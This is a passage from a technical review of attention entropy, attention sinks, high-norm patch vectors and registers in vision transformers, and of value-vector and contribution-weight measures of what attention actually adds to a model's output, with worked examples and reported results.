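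*TQL* (2026) tries to keep entropy from falling too far in transformers that estimate the value of actions in reinforcement learning. It guides entropy towards a target, and a learned coefficient adjusts the strength of the correction. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) also uses a target, in small transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. It penalises the gap between the target and the average of

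$$S_q = \frac{1-\sum_j a_j^{\,q}}{q-1}, \qquad 1<q\le 2 ,$$

which at *q* = 2 is one minus the sum of squared weights.

Other methods push entropy down. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) applies a small penalty to each head whose entropy deviates by more than a set margin. *Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* penalises only excess entropy and learns a separate strength for each head. This second method improved perplexity by up to 20% in models such as GPT-2, while entropy fell in the early layers and the heads overlapped less. Falling entropy can therefore accompany better predictions. However, the method can also learn softmax temperatures, and the improvement doesn't show that lower entropy was the cause.

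In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to simulate a stack, a simple form of computer memory, and then to find the value paired with a given marker among 30 pairs. Five of its eight heads ended up with an entropy of about 0.8 and the other three with about 3.0. In nats, these values correspond to about 2 and 20 effective tokens.

Transferring only the three lowest-entropy heads to a new model preserved the benefit of the earlier stack training, while transferring the three highest-entropy heads brought almost none. Jiang and colleagues then used a penalty to push three heads towards an entropy of 0.8 in a model without the stack training. Over ten runs, this model performed much worse than the one with the stack training. They conclude that low entropy was a side effect of what the useful heads had learned.

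An entropy penalty favors concentrated attention regardless of which token receives it. With 61 tokens in the input, a head could reach 0.8 nats by giving 0.89 of its attention to a sink and spreading the rest evenly over the other 60, without singling out the right pair.

### Interpreting a falling curve

A falling entropy curve could reflect a growing sink, sharper selection or a numerical failure. Three further measurements help to distinguish them.

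| Cause | Sink weight | Content entropy | Query–key norm, gradients and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing sink | Rises | Changes little | Stable |
| Sharper selection | Changes little | Falls | Norm may grow gradually; gradients and loss stay stable |
| Numerical failure | May rise | May fall to near 0 | Norm and gradients jump; loss spikes or diverges |

Attention can sharpen harmlessly when each token attends to itself. Comparing the entropy of the averaged attention rows with the average entropy of the individual rows helps identify this case.

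These causes can occur together, and different heads can change for different reasons. An average over the whole model can hide a failure in a few layers. In the deepest translation models of Zhai and colleagues, for example, collapse affected only some of the deep layers. Recording the measurements for each layer or head is therefore safer, and using the same text at every checkpoint keeps changes in the input from affecting the curve.

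## Image patches that carry unequal amounts of information

The content of an image also affects entropy. A vision transformer cuts every image into patches of equal size, but some patches carry much more information than others. In a photograph of a bird against a clear sky, 150 of the 196 patches may be almost identical blue squares. Entropy counts each square as a separate input, although one of them carries nearly as much information as all 150.

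### A bird against the sky

Suppose the bird fills the other 46 patches, and a query's score for each of them is 2 higher than for each sky patch. A bird patch then gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of a sky patch. The bird receives 69% of the attention although it covers only 23% of the area. Normalised entropy is still 0.91, which looks like nearly even attention.

The identity that separated sinks from other tokens also works for regions of an image. If region $g$ holds a share $p_g$ of the attention, and $H_g$ is the entropy within it after rescaling, then

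$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g + \sum_g p_g H_g .$$

The split between bird and sky contributes 0.62 of the 4.81 nats of entropy. The spread over the bird's 46 patches adds 2.66, and the spread over the 150 sky patches adds 1.53. Most of the entropy therefore comes from how finely the grid divides each region.

Grouping the patches removes that part, but the remaining 0.62 nats is hard to interpret by itself. Attention spread evenly over the patches would give 0.54, because the sky is much larger than the bird. As a head shifts its attention from the sky to the bird, the entropy of the split rises to 0.69, when each region gets half, and then falls.

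### Comparing attention with area

A better comparison is with the attention each region would get if the head ignored content. With $b_g$ as the region's share of the image area, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this baseline is

$$D = \sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{b_g} .$$

The divergence is 0 when every region gets attention in proportion to its size. In the bird example it is 0.47 nats, and it would reach its maximum of 1.45 if the bird received all the attention. A head that attended only to the sky would score 0.27, so the divergence measures how far attention departs from area, but the regional shares are also needed to show which regions get more than their share.

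If every patch counts as its own region, the divergence is $\ln n - H$, so it gives no information beyond entropy. In this example it is also 0.47, because attention is even within the bird and within the sky. In a real image, only the patch version includes unevenness inside each region.

The next table shows the effect of shrinking the patches from 16 to 8 pixels, or of cropping out the top half of the picture, which is all sky. The scores are held fixed throughout, although a real model's scores would change.

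| | Original | Smaller patches | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 196 | 784 | 98 |
| Bird's share of the area | 23% | 23% | 47% |
| Bird's share of the attention | 69% | 69% | 87% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Entropy of the bird–sky split, nats | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Divergence from area, nats | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Attention per unit of area, bird against sky | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

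Smaller patches raise normalised entropy but leave the regional measures unchanged. Cropping changes every measure except the ratio of attention per unit of area, which stays at 7.4. The bird's share of attention rises while the divergence falls, because the bird now fills almost half the picture and its baseline share is 47%. The ratio is therefore the safest measure for comparing photographs with different framing.

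Area is also not always the right baseline. Most DINOv2 heads in the study by Nozawa and colleagues concentrated around the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put their subjects. Such a head would exceed the area baseline on a centred bird even if it responded only to position. Averaging the head's attention over many other photographs gives a baseline that accounts for its preference for the centre.

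### Object size and entropy

The size of a region also affects the entropy of the queries inside it. If a patch attends evenly to the patches that look like it, its entropy is the logarithm of their number. A patch on an obstacle that covers four patches would have an entropy of 1.39 nats, and a patch in the sky, which covers 150, would have 5.01 nats.

Lis, Rottmann and colleagues (2022) used this difference in *AttEntropy* to find objects that a model had never learned to recognise. In transformers trained to label every pixel of an image, they averaged the attention weights over each layer's heads, discarded the CLS token, and computed the entropy of each patch's row. Patches on small, distinct objects attended mostly to the same object and had low entropy, while patches on a road attended to the whole road and had high entropy.

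Averaging over layers helped to suppress unusual values in some isolated road patches. Lis and colleagues chose the layers using an artificial image of a circle on a textured background, keeping those where entropy was clearly lower inside the circle. They tested the method on two sets of road scenes with unfamiliar obstacles, and on pictures of hazards at sea and rocks on an artificial lunar surface. The scores are average precision, which is 100 if every obstacle pixel ranks above every non-obstacle pixel.

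| Source of the map | Lost and Found (roads) | Road Obstacles 21 | Sea | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, SETR model | 73.0 | 71.3 | 59.6 | 34.7 |
| Entropy, DPT model | 57.0 | 55.1 | 71.9 | 35.1 |
| Entropy, Segformer model | 51.2 | 32.1 | 55.8 | 34.0 |
| CLS attention, DINO model | 26.4 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 32.5 |

Entropy beat CLS attention in most of these comparisons, although the models also differ in how they were trained. Specialised methods that need no obstacle training beat entropy on the road images, with scores of up to 81.1 and 87.8. On the lunar images, entropy was barely better than CLS attention.

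Lis and colleagues recommend the method for small to medium-sized objects. A lorry that fills most of the frame would probably have high entropy, like the road, because its patches have many similar patches to attend to. Low entropy here suggests a small region, which is often but not always an object.

### Removing high-entropy patches

Aizawa and Igaue use the same pattern to speed up vision transformers. In DeiT-S, a small model trained on labelled photographs, they saw that entropy tends to be low on the main object and high in the background. At layers 4, 7 and 10, their method removes the patches with the highest entropy, and they fine-tune the model with this pruning in place. With a keep rate of 0.7, each step keeps 70% of the remaining patches, so the number falls from 196 to about 137, then 96, then 67.

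The paper's abstract describes low-entropy patches as ones that "receive selective and concentrated attention", but the formula uses each patch's own row of attention weights, so it measures how narrowly the patch attends to others. A patch that attends to a single neighbour can have very low entropy even if no other patch attends to it.

On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of everyday photographs, DeiT-S reached 86.74% accuracy without pruning. At a keep rate of 0.7, which cuts computation by about 35%, accuracy was 86.72% with the best entropy score (Rényi order 10) and 85.60% with order 2. EViT, an earlier method that ranks patches by attention weight, reached 86.46%. With a larger model, EViT beat every order of entropy at four of the seven keep rates.

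The results for FGVC Aircraft, a test of telling similar aircraft apart, are much less regular. DeiT-S scored 79.7% on it without pruning.

| Keep rate | Patches left, approximately | EViT | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 5 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 143 | 71.3% | 77.5% | 71.6% | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 72.1% | 77.7% | 67.5% | 76.8% | 74.3% |
| 0.7 | 67 | 78.9% | 72.9% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
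| 0.6 | 42 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 78.8% | 68.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| 0.4 | 13 | 73.7% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 77.4% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 77.0% | 64.5% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 77.1% |

With order 2, the model scored 67.5% when about 100 patches were left and 80.0% when only 13 were. EViT also did better with 5 patches than with 143. Removing most of the patches is unlikely to make an aircraft easier to identify, so much of this variation probably comes from differences between fine-tuning runs. The table gives one accuracy per setting, with no estimate of how much repeated runs would differ.

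Aizawa and Igaue acknowledge that accuracy varies considerably with the order and recommend tuning it for each keep rate. They also compare the best of their four orders with the single EViT result. With results this noisy, the best of four runs will often beat a single run even if the methods are equally good. The aircraft figures are therefore weak evidence for preferring any particular order, or for preferring entropy to attention weight.

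On photographs of flowers, EViT did better under heavy pruning. At a keep rate of 0.3, it scored 86.2%, while the four entropy scores ranged from 67.3% to 84.5%. Close-up petals can fill most of a frame, so their patches might have the high entropy that the entropy method treats as background. Chance may again explain part of the gap.

### Patches with very large vectors

Uninformative patches can also take on a different role inside the model. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated bright spots that often fell on plain background in DINOv2's CLS attention maps. The maps from DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, were clean. The patches at these spots had final vectors roughly ten times as long as normal. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100, while 2.37% exceeded 150, which would be about 6 patches in an image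 of 256.

These patches were very similar to their four neighbours when they entered the network, so they added little information about the picture. Their norms separated from those of the other patches around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had such patches. But OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from labels, had them in medium-sized models too.

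To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single patch vectors. They trained some to recover local information, the patch's position and pixels, and others to classify the whole image.

| Test | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
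| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm patch carries little information about its own part of the image and much about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store and process global information. A CLS row that concentrates on such patches may have low entropy without focusing on any object, and its largest weight may be on a patch of empty sky.

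To fix this, they added registers, extra tokens with learned starting values that the model can use for storage but that are not part of its output. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. They used four in most experiments, which increased computation by less than 2%. The long vectors then appeared in the registers and no longer in the patches. On the aircraft test, accuracy was 73.3% using a high-norm patch from a model without registers and 71.1% using the register from a model with one.

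Registers slightly improved DINOv2 on ordinary tasks, raising ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. The largest gain was with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch vectors. The share of PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs in which LOST correctly located an object changed as follows.

| Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| DeiT-III | 11.7% | 27.1% |
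| OpenCLIP | 38.8% | 37.1% |

OpenCLIP got slightly worse with registers, although they removed its long vectors too. LOST used value vectors for this model, and these showed no visible artefacts even without registers. The original DINO, which never had the problem, still did best, with 61.9%.

### Repeating the register study on other models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model and also found long vectors in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. The medium-sized OpenCLIP model was at least as badly affected as a much larger one, so model size alone does not determine whether long vectors appear.

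The comparisons treat the 2% of patches with the longest vectors as outliers, so every model has outliers by definition. In the small DINOv2 model, which has no real ones, image classification was only slightly more accurate with this group than with ordinary patches (57.0% against 55.6%). In OpenCLIP the difference was larger (69.5% against 59.2%). Models that merge patches or restrict attention to windows behaved differently. In one of them, the longest vectors revealed a patch's position perfectly but were worse than ordinary patches for classification.

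Baxevanakis and colleagues also warn that a patch can receive very high CLS attention without its vector having a large norm. In their DINOv2-Large example, a strong spot in the attention map had no counterpart in the map of norms. This may be partly because of the layer they measured. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) report that norms in this model fall sharply in the last layer, so they measured norms one layer earlier. A study that looks for unusual patches should therefore check norms at several depths, as well as attention.

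### Adding registers without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced where the long vectors come from and used what they found to add registers to models that were already trained. In a medium-sized OpenCLIP model, the long vectors appear after the feed-forward part of layer 6, which processes each token separately. The CLS token then attends strongly to the patches with these vectors. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on these patches.

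For each such neuron, the researchers copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The long vector and the CLS attention then appeared at the chosen patch. Changing random neurons had little effect. This is strong evidence that the neurons determine where the outliers form, although other parts of the network may contribute.

The same edit can move the outliers from the image into an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. Switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, but moving their activity to the new token preserved it. The model evidently needs the outliers, though they don't have to be in any particular patch.

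| | No registers | Added afterwards | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| DINOv2, objects located on VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| DINOv2, overlap of CLS map with object | 38.3% | 38.9% | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP, objects located on VOC 2007 | 30.8% | 30.9% | – |
| OpenCLIP, overlap of CLS map with object | 34.7% | 40.0% | – |

The added register closed most of the gap in object discovery. DINOv2's map looked cleaner with trained registers, but its overlap scores with the outlined objects were lower. The two DINOv2 models came from separate training runs, so registers may not have caused the whole difference.

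Jiang and colleagues also used the edit to hide information. Printing a misleading word on an object can make CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, name the word instead of the object. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the writing cut the success rate to 7.5%, about the same as blanking out the text. A patch that becomes an outlier therefore loses most of its local content, which agrees with the earlier tests on linear models.

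### Cleaner maps can be less informative

A map of CLS attention is often used to explain which parts of an image produced the model's output. This works only if the output comes mainly from the patches on the map. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that it no longer does in large DINOv2 models with registers.

In the two smaller models, the last-layer CLS token attended mostly to patches. In the two larger ones, it attended more to registers, although this varied widely between images. Lappe and Giese removed either the patches or the registers from the last attention step and compared the results with the normal output. With patches alone, the small models arranged images by similarity almost exactly as before. In the largest model, registers alone reproduced the normal arrangement better than patches alone did,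 and a classifier trained on the normal output did poorly on the patch-only output.

For one image, the CLS map looked clean, but the part of the output that came from patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the total output. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the map gave almost no information about the output. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this extreme for every image.

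Removing the registers does not fully solve the problem. In the largest DINOv2 model without them, the CLS token's vector from the previous layer contributed much more to the final output than the patches did. That vector already held information about the image from earlier layers. Lappe and Giese suggest building future models without registers and without this direct path for the CLS token, but they did not test how that would affect accuracy.

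Any patch map should be reported with the attention weights on register tokens. If a CLS token puts 0.8 of its attention on registers and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over 20 patches, a map rescaled to the patches alone looks the same as if the token had spread all of its attention evenly over those 20 patches.

### Lazy aggregation

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that the long vectors are only a late symptom. Image-level labels don't indicate where the object is, and attention lets any patch draw information from any other. Because most patches in a typical photograph are background, they argue, the easiest solution is for the model to spread information about the object into the background and build its summary from there. They call this lazy aggregation.

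The evidence uses a "patch score", which is the cosine similarity between a patch's final vector and the final CLS vector. This is not an attention weight, which depends on queries and keys, so a patch can resemble the CLS token and still receive little attention from it. The Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest patch score lies inside the box around the object.

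| Model | Long vectors | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a convolutional network | No | 68.4 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 42.7 |
| Vision transformer with registers | No | 41.5 |
| DINO vision transformer | No | 45.3 |
| OpenCLIP vision transformer | Yes | 39.8 |
| OpenCLIP vision transformer with registers | No | 37.6 |

Registers removed the long vectors but slightly lowered the score, and DINO scored low even though it had no long vectors. The score also needs an area baseline, because a randomly chosen patch would fall in the box with a probability equal to the box's average share of the image. If boxes covered 40% of the image on average, a score of 42.7 would be barely better than chance.

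Shi and colleagues hid patches of the input image and classified it again. Hiding the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of the image, did not reduce accuracy, and in one case raised it by 1.2 points. Hiding the same number of low-scoring patches reduced accuracy by up to 60 points. The high-scoring patches were therefore mostly dispensable background, even though their final vectors resembled the summary of the image. This fits the idea that information about the object had spread into them. It does not show that the model can do without their tokens as storage, because hiding a patch's pixels need not remove its token from the network.

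Two further experiments changed the conditions that supposedly cause lazy aggregation. Increasing the patch width from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10% and raised Point-in-Box from 44 to 52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Restricting every layer of a smaller model to local windows raised Point-in-Box from 50.1 to 59.8 but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Both results agree with the theory, though each change also affects the model in other ways.

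Shi and colleagues then changed how the model forms its summary, the CLS vector. For each component, they averaged only the patches whose values changed least under a smoothing filter. This raised Point-in-Box from 42.7 to 55.1 in the ordinary model and from 44.5 to 69.7 in DINO, and removed the long vectors. They take this as evidence that the long vectors result from lazy aggregation.

Darcet and colleagues wrote before this criticism, but their results support a reply. They introduced registers to protect local information and clean up attention maps, and this improved object discovery in DINOv2 by 20 points. Point-in-Box is a poor guide to that ability, since DINO scores only 45.3 but does very well with LOST. However, register storage cannot explain why the patches most similar to the CLS token still lie outside the object in so many images once the model has registers. The two accounts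 partly concern different properties of a patch, and a model can have one problem without the other.

### Patches that copy from the CLS token

Ma and colleagues propose that both effects begin when patches attend to the CLS token. Each time a patch does so, it takes in some of the global summary. After several layers, its vector resembles the CLS vector. The CLS token then attends to it more, and the two can reinforce each other.

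In a simplified network with only attention and a residual stream, where the CLS token keeps a fixed direction, they prove that this process makes patches more alike. If every patch gives the CLS token at least a share ε of its attention in every layer, the largest gap between a patch and the CLS token, relative to the length of the CLS vector, satisfies

$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)\rho_\ell .$$

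With ε = 0.1, the gap after 24 layers is at most 29% of its original size. The result applies to all patches equally, so it cannot explain why only some background patches develop long vectors.

For real models, Ma and colleagues defined "rogue" patches as background patches that receive more attention from the CLS token in the final layer than any patch on the object. In DINOv2-Large, these patches attended unusually strongly to the CLS token from about layer 13, peaking at 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply a few layers later, and the CLS token began to attend strongly to them after that.

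The researchers then limited how much attention any patch could give the CLS token and shared the excess among the other tokens in proportion to their weights.

| Limit on attention to CLS | Norm of rogue patches | CLS attention to rogue patches | To object patches | To other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 0.286 | 0.415 | 0.221 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 0.247 | 0.410 | 0.258 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 0.216 | 0.419 | 0.271 |
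| 0.1 | 173 | 0.139 | 0.450 | 0.293 |
| 0 | 124 | 0.115 | 0.450 | 0.301 |

The steady fall in the norms is good evidence that copying from the CLS token helps produce them. The fall in attention is a little less convincing, because the researchers selected rogue patches for their extreme attention, and almost any disturbance would tend to make that attention less extreme. More of the freed attention went to ordinary background than to the object. The effect was much smaller in OpenCLIP, where norms fell by 18% and attention to rogue patches by 10%.

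Blocking this attention also improved object discovery with TokenCut, another label-free method. On VOC 2007, the score rose from 52.4% to 62.1% in the largest DINOv2 model, but only from 60.1% to 61.7% in DINOv2-Large. With trained registers, the two models scored 64.8% and 65.6%.

Ma and colleagues regard both long vectors and lazy aggregation as later consequences of this copying. But they traced the order of events across the layers of a trained model, whereas Shi and colleagues followed a model through training and found a low Point-in-Box score from the start. An effect that appears first in the layers of a trained model may not have developed first during training. Settling the question would require training a model from scratch with the path from the CLS token to the patches blocked, which Ma and colleagues leave to future work because of the computation involved.

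### Visual sinks in vision-language models

Vision-language models convert images into tokens for a language model, so the problem also affects the attention of text tokens. *See What You Are Told* (2025) examines image tokens that receive high attention despite being irrelevant to the word being processed. Like text sinks, these visual sinks have massive activations, which occur in the same components as in the beginning-of-text token. Relevant image tokens lack them. This suggests that visual sinks arise from properties of the image tokens themselves, regardless of the text.

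Some of these high-attention spots probably originate in the image encoder. Jiang and colleagues found that long patch vectors from the encoder of a LLaVA model also drew attention in its language model. When they moved these outliers to an added register and did not pass it to the language model, the spots disappeared in their examples. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2 despite the large change in the attention map.

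Visual sinks can make a word's attention to an image look much more selective than it is. Suppose three of 576 image tokens are sinks that share 60% of the attention equally, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 573. Entropy gives an effective number of 48 image tokens, as if the model had picked out a small region. Excluding the three sinks raises the number to 573. Many studies remove only the first text token, which would not correct this error. A study of image attention should also check for image tokens that keep their high weight when the question changes.

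## Attention weight compared with contribution to the output

How much a token adds to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. After the head has summed its weighted value vectors, a learned output matrix $W_O$ maps the sum into the residual stream. Because this map is linear, applying it to each value vector first gives the same result:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j , \qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W_O .$$

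Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose projected value vector $\tilde v$ has a length of 0.2, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose vector has a length of 4. The first token adds a vector of length 0.18 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.4, more than twice as long. These weights have an entropy of 0.33 nats, or 1.4 effective inputs, so the head looks sharply focused on the token that adds less.

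### Correcting for the length of value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rVert$. They tested this on BERT-base with the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. Within a head, the standard deviation of $\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert$ averaged 22% of its mean, so including vector length makes only a modest difference for most tokens. The difference is much larger for special tokens, because $\tilde v_j$ tends to be shortest where the weights are largest.

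| Token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

The vectors for [SEP] are short, so it contributes little to the output when contribution is measured by length. This explains why Clark and colleagues found that slightly changing BERT's attention to [SEP] hardly affects the model's predictions, and it supports their view that attending to [SEP] is a null choice.

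Common words also have short value vectors in BERT. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 is the most common) and its vector length was 0.75, but the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through their value vectors, which an attention map does not show. In a German–English translation model, vector lengths multiplied by attention weights matched words to their translations more accurately than attention weights alone.

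### Sinks with short and long vectors

A strong sink in a head with almost no output must have a short value vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, make this exact. If the sink takes at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, the output is no longer than $\delta$ and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

$$\lVert \tilde v_{\text{sink}}\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon} .$$

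With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the sink's vector can be at most 0.17 long.

Many attention sinks in vision transformers add little to the output, but others don't fit this pattern. In the largest DINOv2 model, Fesser and colleagues found sinks in the early and middle layers whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, they found sinks with value vectors of ordinary length that added nearly the same vector to every patch, which they call "broadcast". Both kinds of sink produce the same bright column in an attention map.

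Interventions confirmed the difference. Setting a short sink vector to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, whereas replacing it with an ordinary value vector changed them substantially. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the vector had a large effect, but replacing it with the head's average sink vector or with a sink vector from another image had a much smaller one. In the heads tested, broadcast sinks therefore mostly added the same thing regardless of the image, like a fixed bias.

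Counting sinks without measuring the length of their vectors can be misleading. Training a large vision transformer with gated attention reduced sinks with short vectors from 0.25 per image to zero, but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Strong sinks became more common overall, even though the gate gave heads another way to output nothing.

### Contribution weights

Length alone ignores direction, although two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. *Contribution Weights*, by Harry Jake Cunningham and Nicola Muça Cirone, accounts for this by projecting each weighted value vector onto the output:

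$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i\cdot a_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j) .$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the vector's length relative to the output's length, and its alignment with the output. The contributions sum to 1 because the weighted vectors sum to $o_i$. If a vector points against the output, its contribution is negative and the others sum to more than 1.

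In this invented example, a sink and two words have two-dimensional value vectors, and the output is (1, 0).

| | Sink | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Projected value vector | (−0.5, 0) | (3, 1) | (4, −3) |
| Weighted vector | (−0.3, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Length of weighted vector | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Cosine with the output | −1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
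| Contribution weight | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The sink has the largest attention weight, but it shortens the output. Its weighted length of 0.30 correctly reflects that the effect is small, but not that it is negative.

The projection also leaves out the vertical parts of A and B, which cancel in the output. Without B's vector, the output would be (0.6, 0.3). That is a change of length 0.5, larger than B's contribution of 0.4. A contribution weight measures a token's share of the actual output, and does not predict exactly how the output would change without that token.

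The same formula works for a whole layer if $o_i$ is the sum of all its heads' outputs. The contributions then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together. Attention weights, by contrast, sum to 1 in every head, including heads that add almost nothing to the layer's output.

### Tests that remove tokens

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether their measure identifies the tokens a model needs. They used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared four scores: attention weight, weight times vector length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. For each head, they averaged a token's score over all later queries. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity. If a score works well, perplexity should rise sharply when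 the top tokens are zeroed and very little when the bottom ones are.

Contribution weights did best on mathematics problems at every removal rate and in every model, and attention weights generally did worst. Adding direction improved results the most. The ranking was mostly the same on ordinary web text. In multiple-choice and other tasks with LLaMA-3.1-8B, contribution weights let the researchers remove more tokens before accuracy fell.

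Cunningham and Cirone excluded sink tokens from removal in these tests. They counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the beginning-of-text token was above 0.95, and argued that removing tokens without meaning would confound a test of semantic importance. In an appendix, they allowed sinks to be removed. Deleting the tokens with the most attention then made the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the largest contributions damaged them gradually.

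The researchers take the collapse to mean that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most important tokens. But in this test, greater damage means a better score, so the collapse counts in favour of attention weights. The main results therefore support contribution weights as a measure of which words matter, but not as a complete ranking of which tokens the model depends on. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also deteriorated early when the researchers removed low-scoring tokens, because most of the measures gave some of its sinks low scores. The tests used absolute values, so they do not show whether the sign of a contribution is informative.

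### How much attention weight explains

Cunningham and Cirone compared the three factors by fitting contribution weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B to each factor alone and to each product of two. The table gives the percentage of variance that each fit explained on web text.

| Factors | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Relative length | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
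| Cosine | 3.6% | 51.8% | 2.8% |
| Weight × length | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Weight × cosine | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Length × cosine | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

Attention weight explains less of the variation in contribution for all tokens together than for the first token or the other tokens separately. The first token usually has a large weight and a small contribution, so no single line fits both groups. Without the first token, attention weight is a fairly useful guide to contribution, and attention weight multiplied by the cosine is a good one. The product of all three factors would explain 100% because it is the definition of the contribution weight. The figures show which factors vary enough to matter, but they don't establish causes.

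The same corrections change entropy. To calculate the entropy of contributions, Cunningham and Cirone took their absolute values and rescaled them to sum to 1. The table gives the average entropies for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and the effective numbers calculated from those averages.

| | All tokens, nats | Effective number | Without first token, nats | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
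| Attention weight | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 13.6 |
| Weight × length | 2.30 | 10.0 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| Contribution | 1.79 | 6.0 | 2.27 | 9.7 |

Contributions are more spread out than attention when the first token is included, but more concentrated when it is excluded. Accounting for vector length mainly corrects for the first token and hardly affects the rest. Accounting for direction narrows the spread among the other tokens from about 13 to 10, because many attended vectors are nearly perpendicular to the output. The models with 1 and 3 billion parameters show the same pattern.

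The first token's average share is less consistent. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it is 0.708 measured by attention weight, 0.159 by weight times length, and 0.142 by contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it falls from 0.632 to 0.147 but then rises to 0.243, so accounting for direction does not always reduce the share further. The paper reports identical shares for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

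### Does the first token cancel the others?

If a sink's value vector were exactly zero, the sink would only scale down the other tokens' contributions. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write the output in that case as $(1-s)\sum_j c_j\tilde v_j$, where $s$ is the sink's weight and the $c_j$ form the content distribution. The factor $1-s$ then works like the gates in newer attention designs.

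Cunningham and Cirone argue that the sink does more than this, because its value vector points partly against the others. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later tokens' value vectors average about +0.2 with one another. They suggest that many small attention weights add up to an unwanted push in the direction the later tokens' vectors share, and that the sink cancels this push.

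Part of their evidence is how the output's length changes with the sink's weight. Let $\kappa$ be the length of the average content vector and $\gamma$ its dot product with the sink's vector. If both stay roughly constant across queries,

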